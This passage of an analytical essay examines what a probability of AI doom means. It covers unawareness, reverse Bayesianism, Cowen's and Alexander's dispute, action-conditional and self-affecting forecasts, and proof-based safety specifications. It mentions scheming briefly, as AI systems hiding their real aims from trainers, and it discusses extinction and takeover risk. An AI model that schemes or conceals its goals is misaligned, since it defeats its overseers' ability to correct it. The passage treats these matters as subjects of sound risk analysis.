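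The merchant's probability would still have left out a great deal. During the Cold War, governments built enough nuclear weapons to kill hundreds of millions of people, and he couldn't have allowed for that by thinking harder about plagues and floods. His ignorance would have made the number less reliable, but it would still have been the probability of the same event. The comparison is therefore a strong objection to a probability of "a bad future", where both the evidence and the meaning of the claim are in doubt, but a weak objection to a probability that everyone dies, where only the evidence is in doubt.

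Permanent disempowerment falls in between. The merchant knew about conquest and slavery, so he could have asked who would command the armies and granaries in 2000, but he could hardly have asked whether people would still be in charge of a stock exchange where computers do most of the trading. A forecaster today who defines disempowerment as loss of control over particular things, such as weapons and food, has a clearer question than one who defines it as loss of "human agency", but her list may reflect what matters in 2026 rather than what will matter later.

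### How far the positions match

The example of 1500 exaggerates how hard the forecaster's job usually is. The merchant was about 270 years away from the first water-powered cotton mills and 445 years from the atomic bomb. But Hubinger's forecast covers ten years, and the usual deadline in surveys and tournaments is 2100.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* accepts that people in 1500 and people today both face a hard problem of control, but lists three features of AI risk with no counterpart in 1500: what people need to control is likely to be far more intelligent than any team of humans, they will probably go extinct if they can't control it, and all of this is likely to happen within a decade or two. The essay acknowledges that Hanson presumably rejects all three claims, so the list doesn't refute him. But the comparison with 1500 can't settle the dispute either, because a person has to take a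 view on those claims before deciding how similar the two cases are.

Garfinkel's Englishman of 1780 may be a better stand-in for us than the merchant. He could have visited a cotton mill and watched one of James Watt's steam engines at work, much as we can use AI systems. But people who lived that close to the change still made large mistakes about it, even when they reasoned from a plausible mechanism. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population would keep pressing against the food supply and hold most people in poverty. His mechanism was clear and fitted most of earlier history. Over the next century, though, the population of England and Wales grew from about nine million to more than thirty million, and by the end of it ordinary people were eating better.

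We know more about AI than the merchant knew about steam, since researchers can train a system, test it and change it. But they have no agreed account of how AI systems would or wouldn't lead to catastrophe. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that without such an account, new evidence may do little to reduce disagreement.

Hanson forecasts from the record of economic growth, which includes the industrial revolution. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. If past trends continue, he expects it to start doubling every few months within the next few centuries, most likely because of AI. The change would take roughly a decade, which he thinks is long enough for ordinary testing to reveal problems. In earlier transitions, such as the spread of farming and industry, large parts of the world grew together, rather than one tiny part suddenly exterminating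 the rest.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that we need some grasp of the mechanism before we can tell which trend applies. If someone accidentally dropped a 100-megaton nuclear weapon on New York, nobody would use the history of economic growth to predict whether humanity would survive. They would think about what such an explosion does. One commenter answered that the essay appealed only to uncertainty and offered no other basis for estimating how fast AI would advance. Both points seem right. The example shows that a trend can be irrelevant, but we know this one is irrelevant only because we understand bombs so well.

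The essay on "normal technology" draws a gloomier lesson from the same history. Farming worsened health for about ten thousand years before the benefits came, and industry did so for about a hundred, so AI might bring a very short and very bad period. The author offers odds of two to one that, if advanced AI has led to a fairly good future by 2040, people will widely agree that it did net harm for a while. This forecast rests on few cases. Vaccines and sanitation did good from the start, and the author got the other examples of harmful transitions by asking ChatGPT what the essay admits was a leading question. New technologies may also be the wrong reference class, since AI might resemble a new species more than a new industry. Still, we have a historical record that the merchant lacked, and he probably didn't know that a technology could transform a whole society within a lifetime.

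### Predicting an idea before anyone has it

Philosophers have argued that some of the merchant's ignorance was unavoidable in principle. Karl Popper gave the best-known version of this argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of human knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the course of history. He supported the second premise on logical grounds, arguing that if we could work out today what scientists will discover only tomorrow, we would already have discovered it today.

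Alasdair MacIntyre turned this into a story in *After Virtue* (1981). Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it. MacIntyre concludes that the idea of predicting a radically new concept is incoherent.

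The story shows less than it seems to, because the first speaker could have predicted that within ten years somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. That prediction describes the invention by what it does, so he could believe it to some degree without having any idea how it would work. In 1961 nobody knew exactly how to put people on the moon and bring them back, but engineers could sensibly discuss the chances of doing it by 1970. Popper himself accepted that some predictions about society are possible, such as that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, but he ruled out a science of history that could forecast its whole course.

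"Everyone dies" also describes a future by its result, so MacIntyre's puzzle doesn't apply to it, though it does apply to part of what goes into the forecast. Someone who puts P(doom) at 10% has to allow for the chance that researchers will find a reliable way to align superintelligence. If nobody has had the necessary idea yet, she can't judge whether it would work. She can still estimate the chance of a solution without describing it, by looking at how often researchers have solved roughly similar problems and how fast they are progressing on this one. That evidence is weak, and two careful people could read it very differently.

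### Possibilities that nobody has thought of

The possibility that coal would warm the planet had never crossed the merchant's mind, so he was not merely unsure about it. Philosophers and economists call this condition unawareness. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson use early industrialists as an example, since the greenhouse effect was well beyond the science of their day. They define a person as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or thinking further. Unawareness therefore includes forgetting a familiar danger as well as having no concept of it.

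Unawareness doesn't always lead to bad choices. When Iceland built its first hydroelectric plant in 1904, some people thought importing coal was a reasonable alternative. As far as anyone can tell, climate change played no part in the decision. Steele and Stefánsson judge that the decision was arguably right, although the people who made it didn't know one of the best reasons for it.

A forecaster who suspects she has missed something can add "none of the above" to her table. Philosophers call this a catch-all hypothesis. Chloé de Canson, whose work Steele and Stefánsson discuss, holds that a rational person should always give it some probability. But it is hard to say what the catch-all contains. If it covers every possibility the forecaster hasn't thought of, she would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities to know what was left over, and by assumption she doesn't have one.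 Steele and Stefánsson prefer a more modest catch-all, which stands for whatever the person thinks she may have left out. They don't include even this in their general model, because some people are unaware that they are missing anything.

Part of this difficulty disappears if the forecast is about extinction. Either somebody is alive at noon on 8 September 2036 or nobody is, and those two outcomes cover every future, including the ones no one has imagined. A forecaster who instead divides the future into good and bad has to decide how to classify outcomes she can't describe.

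### What to do when a new possibility turns up

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, ask how people should change their probabilities when they become aware of something new. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, evidence rules possibilities out, so the set of live possibilities shrinks. Karni and Vierø want a rule for cases in which it grows. They distinguish three kinds of discovery:

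- A new consequence. They give syphilis as an example, on the view that it reached Europe from the Americas. People already knew about venereal disease, but not about this one.
- A new action, such as starting a nuclear chain reaction. People already knew about explosions and electricity, and now had a new way to produce them.
- A new link between a known action and a known consequence. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever.

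People can already conceive of extinction by AI, but they are still learning to build the kind of AI that might cause it, and they disagree about whether it would. This makes the case more like the doctors' mistake than the discovery of a disease that nobody had conceived of.

Karni and Vierø's rule is that the old possibilities give up probability in proportion to what they had. If $A$ and $B$ are old possibilities that can't both be true, $P$ is the probability before the discovery and $P^+$ the probability after it, then

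$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P^+(A)}{P^+(B)}.$$

Columbus is another of their examples. Suppose, using invented figures, that he had thought of three outcomes for his voyage and then, before sailing, considered that an unknown continent might lie in the west. If he gives finding it a probability of 40%, each of the original outcomes keeps 60% of its earlier probability.

| Outcome | Before | After |
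|---|---|---|
| He reaches India | 50% | 30% |
| He turns back | 30% | 18% |
| He dies at sea | 20% | 12% |
| He finds an unknown continent | – | 40% |

He still thinks reaching India is two and a half times as likely as dying at sea. Under the rule, he has to choose the 40% himself.

Steele and Stefánsson show that the rule can fail when the new possibility is relevant to the old ones. In one of their cases, you see your partner, who claimed to be working late, going into your best friend's house, and you conclude they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. An affair should now seem less likely relative to the two of them just being good friends. The rule has the same problem in Columbus's case. An unknown continent might block the way to India even if he never reached that continent, so the probability that he reaches India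 should fall by more than its proportional share. Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may hold in the restricted settings for which its supporters designed it.

Even where the rule works, a broad P(doom) can change a lot when a forecaster thinks of a new outcome. Suppose she gives extinction 10%, comfortable disempowerment 20% and a good future 70%. She then thinks of a fourth outcome, in which people survive but which fits none of her descriptions, and gives it 20%. Her old figures fall to 8%, 16% and 56%. Her probability of extinction is now 8% however she judges the new outcome, but her P(doom) on the broad definition rises from 30% to 44% if she finds that outcome terrible and falls to 24% if she finds it splendid.

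A new route to extinction, by contrast, adds no outcome to the table, because a world where everyone has died of an unheard-of cause already counts as extinction. Whether the 10% should change depends on how she got it. If she added up the routes she knew, say 6% for engineered diseases and 4% for war, she left out all the others and should probably raise the total. If she estimated the chance of extinction directly, she may already have allowed for causes she couldn't name. Carlsmith's 5% covers only one route, so it is a lower bound on the total risk and is more likely than an overall estimate to leave out a newly discovered route.

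Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover consequences that they can't yet imagine. Such a person has a degree of belief that she will make such a discovery, and she puts a value on whatever it turns out to be, although there may be nothing to discover. Steele and Stefánsson also think people can learn to recognise when they are likely to be missing something. They mention proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, which even supporters admit would have consequences beyond present science. The history of technology similarly gives us reason to expect surprises from AI, but we can't infer from it whether they will be good.

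*Unawareness as a computational constraint* holds that if a person is unaware of a possibility only because she has limited power to compute, she faces ordinary uncertainty, which precise probabilities suit quite well. This account fits someone who overlooks a danger she would have noticed with another hour to think, but it fits the merchant less well. People needed experiments on air pressure before they could build a working steam engine, and he couldn't have learned the results just by thinking.

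### Cowen's printing press and Alexander's starship

The best-known public argument of this kind starts from the printing press, which the merchant would have known, since Venice was a centre of printing in 1500, about fifty years after Gutenberg. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, says that nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also helped to bring religious wars and, later, the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have it.

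He makes the same claim about fire and fossil fuels, and concludes that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", on which every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. He suggests that people talk themselves into pessimism because destruction is easier to describe than how a complicated new society would hold together, so the longer they argue about the future from scratch, the more likely disaster seems to them. He isn't against alignment work and has funded some, but he thinks society should "take the plunge" with AI.

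Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, *Marginal Revolution*). The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33% at the time, so he thought survival more likely than not, but he objected to treating uncertainty as a reason to expect survival.

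He illustrates this with an alien starship, a hundred miles long, on its way to Earth. Nobody would have any idea what was going to happen, and nobody would relax on that account. He then tries three ways of filling in Cowen's argument:

- Inventions have almost never threatened humanity, so the chance is low unless somebody proves otherwise. Alexander answers that one could just as well count the times when a more intelligent human species appeared and replaced the one before it.
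- Extinction is only one of a hundred possibilities, so it has a chance of about 1%. But the aliens might want to study us, convert us, buy uranium or hand out gingerbread cookies for religious reasons. A person could drive the risk as low as she liked by inventing more harmless stories.
- A danger that nobody has proved has a probability of zero. Early in 2020, some doctors took the lack of evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people as evidence that it didn't.

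The answer about the hundred possibilities is the strongest objection to Cowen's argument, because he goes from saying that each particular scenario is unlikely to saying that extinction is unlikely. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely scenarios. Each has a probability of 1%, so Cowen is right to call each one unlikely. But if everyone dies in fifteen of them, extinction has a probability of 15%. The merchant could not have guessed which of a thousand things would happen to Venice, but he could have known that many of them would be bad for trade.

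Cowen's examples, such as fire and printing, also come from a biased sample, because people can only look back on inventions that humanity survived. This would be true even if some earlier invention had been likely to kill everyone.

A weakness in Alexander's position is his default starting point of 50%, which he also uses in his later defence of such numbers. It depends on how one divides up the possibilities, just like the scenario-counting he has criticised. His main point, that someone with no idea what AI will do can't also call extinction a "distant possibility", doesn't depend on that figure. He notes that the phrase might mean 33%, 5% or 1%.

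Cowen argues not only that uncertainty is safe but also that giving up AI wouldn't prevent radical change. He imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and answers that there is no way to stay on the ground. He says most living Americans have known an unusually stable world, with no radical change in technology and with American power keeping them fairly safe. In his view, that period is ending whatever people decide about AI, and a country that gives up AI may face the same turmoil without the benefits, or find that China has built it instead. Alexander doesn't address this argument in his reply. It is the better half of Cowen's case because it compares building AI with the alternative, but that comparison requires some estimate of how dangerous each course is. Cowen relies on such an estimate when he expects the good from AI to outweigh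 the bad considerably, and a radical agnostic isn't entitled to one.

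## How the number depends on what people do

An ordinary P(doom) combines the danger from building advanced AI and the danger from holding back into a single average, weighted by how likely the speaker thinks each course is. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the concept "badly misleading" because the outcome depends on choices that people can still make. Humanity could make doom almost inevitable within decades, with nuclear weapons or engineered viruses if not with AI, or it could make doom extremely unlikely. Nielsen began to dislike the phrase when he kept hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if nothing they did could change the number. As a teenager in the 1980s he had worried about the ozone hole, a problem that an international treaty later largely dealt with.

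### Two forecasters who agree about AI

Here is a case with invented figures. Doom is 40% likely if AI developers race one another and 5% likely if they coordinate. If $c$ is the chance that they coordinate, then

$$P(\text{doom}) = 0.40\,(1-c) + 0.05\,c = 0.40 - 0.35\,c.$$

Suppose two forecasters agree that the risk is 5% if AI developers coordinate and 40% if they don't. One gives coordination a 20% chance and reports 33%, while the other gives it an 80% chance and reports 12%. They disagree only about what governments and companies will do, though someone comparing the two numbers might think the first forecaster was far more worried about the technology. A third forecaster, who thinks the risk is 33% whether or not developers coordinate, reports the same number as the first. Yet she sees no point in a treaty to secure coordination, which the first thinks would cut the risk from 40% to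 5%.

Low numbers are especially easy to misread. A critic writing on LessWrong in 2026 had met people who gave a low P(doom) because they thought rushing ahead was so obviously dangerous that humanity was bound to slow down. If a government took their number as reassurance and stopped trying to coordinate, it would face the 40% risk instead.

The same critic thinks talking in probabilities encourages people to behave like spectators. A man who tells his wife there is an 8% chance they will divorce within five years may raise the chance by saying so, and if she answers with 14%, the chance may rise again. When the head of a company predicts that rivals won't slow down, the rivals may conclude that this company won't either.

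The critic would rather ask people for their reasons. Someone might put the odds of doom at 99 to 1 before reading about a promising alignment technique, and at 9 to 1 afterwards. Reading about the technique shifted their odds by a factor of 11 towards survival, though their P(doom) is still an alarming 90%. A listener who started at even odds and found the technique equally convincing would go from 50% to about 8%.

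The average is still meaningful. An insurer can set a sensible fire premium for a building by factoring in the chance that the owner will repair the wiring. But the owner, who is deciding whether to repair it, needs to know the risk of fire both with and without the repair.

### Yudkowsky's question

Yudkowsky, whom some people have credited with inventing P(doom), wishes people would stop exchanging P(doom) estimates. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he says that people should want "action-conditional doom", and that two people with the same number may have very different ideas of how things work. He would rather ask what minimum policy would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction.

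Readers found that question hard to pin down too. They asked whether he meant policy set by the United Nations, American regulators, or a few people at the top of each laboratory, and whether a policy that leaves a 10% chance of extinction counts as preventing it. One reader imagined asking, in 1920, for the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France within fifty years. Someone could have had good advice about keeping the peace and still been unable to answer.

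Another reader defended conditional numbers. This reader constantly compares the risk of takeover with and without scheming (AI systems hiding their real aims from the people who train them), and asks how the risk would change if a responsible company had a three-year lead. Anyone deciding which safety work to fund can hardly avoid such comparisons. Yudkowsky's question has an advantage, though, because its answer identifies an action someone could take.

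### Which condition

Some numbers given as P(doom) assume that people have made a certain choice. One of Isaac King's examples in *Stop talking about p(doom)* is the chance that, if somebody builds superintelligence, we die shortly afterward.

The post about Yudkowsky's thread recommends separating at least two numbers: the probability of doom if somebody builds superintelligence soon, under present conditions and techniques, and the probability of doom all things considered. The first depends on how hard the problem is, and the second also depends on how competently humanity will handle it. One reader objected that techniques will have changed by the time anyone builds superintelligence, so the first number could greatly overstate the risk, and expected people to quote it as a prediction of what will happen.

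Conditional numbers can also mislead if the condition is itself a symptom of danger. Governments and companies are more likely to coordinate when AI looks frightening, so news that they have coordinated would be partly bad news. In this invented example, nobody yet knows whether AI is hard or easy to control:

| | AI is hard to control | AI is easy to control |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 50% | 50% |
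| Chance that developers coordinate | 80% | 10% |
| Doom if they race | 70% | 5% |
| Doom if they coordinate | 20% | 1% |

Coordination greatly reduces the risk in both columns. But because developers mostly coordinate when AI is hard to control, someone who learns only that they have coordinated should put doom at about 18%, compared with about 17% if she learns only that they are racing. Someone deciding whether to bring about coordination should ignore those figures, because her decision doesn't change how hard AI is to control. She should keep the odds that it is hard to control at 50–50 and compare 10.5% with coordination to 37.5% with racing. Greaves's double bars serve the same purpose.

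### Forecasts that change what happens

A published forecast can change the behaviour it depends on. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible using theory and statistics alone, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did.

To see the problem with P(doom), return to the 40% and the 5%, and suppose that the public responds to a forecast in such a way that the chance of coordination equals the announced figure, $F$. The risk is then $0.40 - 0.35F$. A forecaster who announces 12% gets little coordination, and the true risk is about 36%. If she announces 33%, the true risk is about 28%. The only figure that is still correct after she publishes it solves

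$$F = 0.40 - 0.35F, \qquad F = \frac{0.40}{1.35} \approx 30\%.$$

If she started at 12% and kept publishing whatever risk her last figure had produced, she would announce 36%, then 27%, then 30%, and end up very close to that answer. The figures converge because the public's response to each extra point in the forecast lowers the risk by only about a third of a point.

A self-consistent forecast isn't necessarily the best one to publish. Announcing 100% would guarantee coordination and cut the risk to 5%, so a forecaster who cares more about survival than accuracy has a motive to exaggerate, at least until people stop believing her.

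Paying the forecaster for accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the forecast with the best expected score is almost never the self-consistent one, under fairly mild assumptions. In this example, if we ignore that she couldn't be paid after doom, she gets the best expected Brier score by announcing 34%, which produces a risk of 28%. She gains by overstating the danger because the overstatement makes survival more likely and the outcome easier to predict.

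Other responses can produce several self-consistent forecasts, or none. But if the resulting probability changes with the announced probability without any jumps, at least one public forecast will be self-consistent. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani reached this result in a 1954 paper, as did Herbert Simon in another that year, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain it in *Performative Prediction*. On a square graph with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, the self-consistent forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. An unbroken curve that runs from the left side to the right side within the square must touch that diagonal somewhere.

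The line may touch the diagonal more than once. Suppose a frightening forecast makes developers lose faith in one another. They are certain to coordinate if the announced figure is 10% or less, certain to race if it is 30% or more, and steadily less likely to coordinate in between. Then 5%, about 17% and 40% are all self-consistent. A forecaster who knew everything about AI and human behaviour could announce either 5% or 40% and be right, provided that people listened to her, because her announcement would determine whether developers coordinated or raced. A forecast of 17% would also be correct, but it is unstable. If she said 18%, the risk would become 19%, and further updates would raise it to 40%.

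*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models self-fulfilling forecasts, such as those of inflation, by letting the true probability move part of the way towards the announced one. If it moved the whole way, every forecast would be accurate. The paper also models the opposite effect, in which a forecast that a candidate is almost certain to win keeps the candidate's supporters at home and makes the election closer.

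Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. For example, governments might impose coordination only when the published figure is 20% or more, and coordination might lower the risk from 40% to 5%. A forecast of 20% or more would then be wrong because the risk would fall to 5%, and a lower forecast would be wrong because the risk would stay at 40%. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, illustrate this with Covid, where a forecast of many cases leads governments to impose social distancing, which prevents the cases.

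Their remedy is to forecast the outcome separately for each action, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does when it predicts temperatures under different emissions scenarios. The forecast "40% if developers race, 5% if they coordinate" stays correct if publishing it affects the risk only by changing whether developers coordinate. If publishing it also made the race more frantic, the 40% would be wrong.

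Dishonest forecasts are also hard to detect, because people can test only the forecast for the course of action they take. If a forecaster says that a race carries a 90% risk and frightens everyone into coordinating, nobody will find out that the real figure was 40%.

### Predicting and deciding

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argue that a person who is deciding what to do shouldn't assign any probability to her options.

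Suppose the head of an AI company is deciding whether to pause, and somebody offers her a ticket that pays a dollar if she does. Levi argues that if she prefers pausing, she should be willing to pay anything up to the full dollar, because she can pause and collect. On the betting interpretation, her credence that she will pause would then have to be 1. But if she is already certain that she will pause, carrying on is no longer an option for her, and she has nothing left to decide. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) says that credences about one's own choice needn't be incoherent, but he calls them a "useless epiphenomenon", meaning a by-product that plays no part in the decision.

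Spohn argues that a person's willingness to bet on her own actions can depend on the size of the prize. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, illustrates this with a person who will change her plans only for a net gain of more than 4. She will pay 10 for a bet that pays 15 if she adopts the new plan, but she won't pay 4 for one that pays 6, although the odds are the same. No single betting rate describes her, so on this account she has no credence that she will adopt the new plan.

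The thesis also covers events that depend on the person's choice. If $A$ is one of her options and $E$ is such an event, then

$$P(A) = \frac{P(E) - P(E \mid \text{not } A)}{P(E \mid A) - P(E \mid \text{not } A)}.$$

Let $E$ be doom and $A$ be coordination, with the same probabilities of doom as before, 40% without coordination and 5% with it. A P(doom) of 33% then implies that the probability of coordination is $(0.33 - 0.40)/(0.05 - 0.40)$, or 20%. If someone could decide whether developers coordinate, stating her P(doom) would therefore reveal how likely she thinks she is to choose coordination. If Levi and Spohn are right, neither the 33% nor the 20% is useful to her while she decides, but she can still use the 40% and the 5%, which are the probabilities she needs.

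Rabinowicz replies that the betting arguments show only that bets are a poor measure of belief when the offer of a bet changes what a person will do. She may have had good evidence yesterday about what she would choose today, and starting to deliberate doesn't refute it. Having probabilities for her options might even help, because she could spend less time on those she is unlikely to take. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, warns that if people had no credences about their options, this would cause problems for several foundations of probability theory, including the usual definition of conditional probability. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, think such gaps are harmless. They compare a deliberating person to an airport arrivals board whose flaps are still turning, which briefly shows no arrival time while travellers wait.

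Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, takes a middle position, which suits P(doom) best. Two runners might each have a 30% chance of running a marathon, the first because she must win a place in a lottery and the second because she has kept only 30% of her past resolutions to exercise. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the second runner would be wrong to treat her 30% like the odds of a lottery, since she decides whether to train. Her record can still help her plan, just as a smoker who knows how often people fail to quit might arrange for support. Similarly, the leaders of AI companies could use a forecast of 33% to judge how hard coordination will be, but they shouldn't treat it like the chance of an asteroid strike.

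Levi's thesis covers only a person's present options. He allows her to predict other people's choices and her own later ones, so an outside observer can have a P(doom) even on his view. Taken literally, though, the thesis would deny one to anybody whose present choice changes the risk by a billionth, which seems too strict. It makes more sense to ask how much the probability of doom differs between the person's options. Suppose the head of one laboratory thinks doom is 25% likely if she trains the next system and 22% likely if she doesn't, because rivals would build it anyway. She can say the risk is between 22% and 25% without predicting her own decision. For someone who could settle whether all developers coordinate, the range would be 5% to 40%.

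A society rarely makes decisions the way one person does. Even in a parliament, each member can predict how the others will vote. The thesis would apply to humanity only if humanity made the decision as a single body, and it currently has no way to do that.

### One person's share

Most people's own choices hardly affect the total probability of doom. One reader of the LessWrong essay estimated that the best and worst things almost anyone could do would change it by less than 0.01 percentage points. Such a person can coherently state a P(doom), because it is practically the same whatever they do. Another reader pointed out that people also predict things entirely within their control. That reader, alone and typing, could be nearly certain of not saying "Zimbabwe" aloud in the next minute.

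These replies are right about coherence, but they leave out what people can do together. Imagine 5,000 people in laboratories and governments, each of whom could cut the risk by 0.004 percentage points. No one person's choice makes a noticeable difference, but if the effects add up, together they could cut it by 20 percentage points. If they all treat everyone else's behavior as fixed, report a high P(doom) and carry on as before, their forecast may turn out to be accurate partly because they all acted as if they couldn't change the risk.

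Some people go further and treat the decisions of similar thinkers as linked, so that a person who decides to help is in effect deciding for everyone who reasons as she does. Others doubt that many people reason alike enough, since even small differences might break the link. The case for collective action doesn't depend on who is right, because people can also make agreements. Someone deciding whether to join one needs to know how much safer everyone would be if enough others joined, and how likely that is. In the example of racing and coordination, these are 35 percentage points and $c$, and P(doom) merges them into one number.

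### A world without safety work

To measure what a precaution achieves, you have to know what would happen without it. This is easy for an asteroid, because the baseline is the path it would follow if nobody interfered. If engineers were certain to deflect it, the overall chance of disaster would be close to zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission, because the chance is low only if the mission goes ahead.

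Climate change comes from human activity, but it still has a reasonably clear baseline. Forecasters can describe a world in which people burn whatever fuel suits them and nobody cuts emissions for the sake of the climate. A factory owner gains almost nothing from the effect of her own cuts on the climate, so she has little selfish reason to make them. The separation between self-interest and climate action isn't perfect, since people also buy solar panels because they are cheap.

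If nobody did anything about AI, there would be no advanced AI and no risk from it. Forecasters who want a baseline therefore seem to imagine that AI becomes more capable while work on safety stands still. But companies try to make their systems reliable and controllable as part of making a good product. Nielsen even says that "most concrete alignment work is capabilities work". He thinks newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions if ChatGPT had been as easy to get to do terrible things as Tay, an early Microsoft chatbot. He compares alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, because nobody would build bombs that exploded at random.

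Without safety work, each AI system would be more dangerous, but companies would also sell fewer of them, investors would put in less money, and superintelligence would probably arrive later. The world might therefore be either more or less dangerous than it is.

One answer is that commercial motives produce only some kinds of safety. A factory farmer has good reason to keep cows alive but not to treat them well. Similarly, an AI company may have good reason to stop a chatbot insulting customers but not to spend years checking whether a much more capable system has hidden goals. This suggests a different baseline, in which companies do only the safety work that pays for itself. But how much safety work pays for itself depends on what customers fear, what courts make companies pay for and which laws apply, all of which may change as people become more worried about AI.

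A forecaster can avoid most of this trouble by comparing two courses of action that she can describe. For example, she could give the risk if every leading laboratory keeps its present safety staff and testing rules until 2035, and the risk if they all double that staff in 2027. A government deciding whether to pay for the extra staff needs only the difference between these two figures, even though neither is the risk "without safety work".

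## Whether defining the outcome is part of preventing it

A government that pays for extra safety staff also has to tell them what to prevent. Some researchers think that working this out exactly is much of the job. Their view is easy to confuse with two stronger ones, so it helps to set out all three:

- A precise definition of the catastrophe is necessary, because nobody can prevent what they haven't defined.
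- A precise definition is sufficient, because prevention will follow once people have one.
- Producing the definition is a large share of the work, though a good deal of other work remains.

Defining an existential catastrophe isn't enough to prevent one. "No living humans at noon GMT on 8 September 2036" is a very precise definition, but writing it down hasn't made anyone safer. Whether a definition is necessary depends on the kind of prevention. A treaty has to define something, but a worried engineer can stop work without a definition. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September 2026, at what its leaders called "a real competitive cost". AI companies had no agreed limit at the time.

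The claim about the share of the work has a better argument behind it:

1. An exact statement of what must not happen lets people test for it, build systems that avoid it and write it into agreements.
2. People already know how to do the testing, building and enforcing, or AI is making these jobs cheaper.
3. For AI, nobody has yet stated exactly what must not happen, and doing so is hard.
4. So stating it is a large part of the work that remains.

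Cryptography is the best evidence that an exact statement can change what people build. Early designers made up a cipher, waited for somebody to break it and patched it. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a definition of a secure cipher in the form of a game. An attacker picks two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, chosen by a coin toss, and guesses which it is. The cipher is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance:

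$$\left|\,P(\text{the attacker guesses right}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is negligibly small. This ruled out every public-key cipher that always encrypts a given message in the same way, because the attacker could encrypt both messages herself and compare. Designers had to build randomness into encryption.

Goldwasser has since co-founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), which hopes to repeat this for AI. It argues that testing can find failures but can't show that a whole class of failures is absent. It also describes cryptography as a field where "definitions and constructions develop together", and history supports this. Some ciphers that meet the 1982 definition fail against an attacker who can get other messages decrypted, so cryptographers later wrote a stronger definition. Because they never finished defining security before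 the engineering began, it is hard to say what share of the work the defining was.

### Proof and specification

The most ambitious plan for building AI to meet an exact specification came out of a British research programme. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, suggested combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs. In 2024, he and his colleagues developed the idea into a family of approaches called guaranteed safe AI, which have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

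Suppose an AI system controls a city's water treatment. The world model covers how doses of chlorine, the flow of water and the temperature determine what comes out of the taps. The specification $S$ requires the chlorine at every tap to stay between 0.2 and 4 milligrams per litre. The verifier then proves that

$$P_{\text{model}}(\text{the water violates } S \text{ this year}) \le \varepsilon.$$

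The people drinking the water care about harm in the real city, and for them the guarantee is weaker:

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + P(\text{the model is wrong}) + P(\text{harm that } S \text{ permits}).$$

The proof might put the chance of violating the specification at one in a million, while the model has a 2% chance of being wrong in a way that matters. There might also be a 5% chance of harm that the specification permits, such as lead from old pipes when the specification covers only chlorine. The total chance of harm could then be as high as about 7%, and lowering the proof's figure a thousandfold would barely change that.

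Proofs used to take so much work that few people reached this problem. In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that seL4, the core of a small operating system, behaves as its specification requires. The proof took roughly 20 person-years and ran to about 200,000 lines, for about 8,700 lines of code. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how a researcher at the start-up Resolution used AI agents to write a computer-checkable version of the resolution of singularities, a deep theorem in geometry. The researcher and the agents first produced a 112-page plan broken into small steps. The work then took about a week and an estimated $135,000 of computing, and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

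When proofs take less work, the specification becomes a larger share of the total. If a specification takes 5 person-years and its proof takes 20, the specification is a fifth of the work. If AI cuts the proof to a tenth of a person-year, the specification becomes 98% of the work, although it is as hard to write as before. Mathematicians had known exactly what the theorem on resolution of singularities stated since Heisuke Hironaka proved it in 1964, whereas nobody working on AI safety has such an exact statement to prove.

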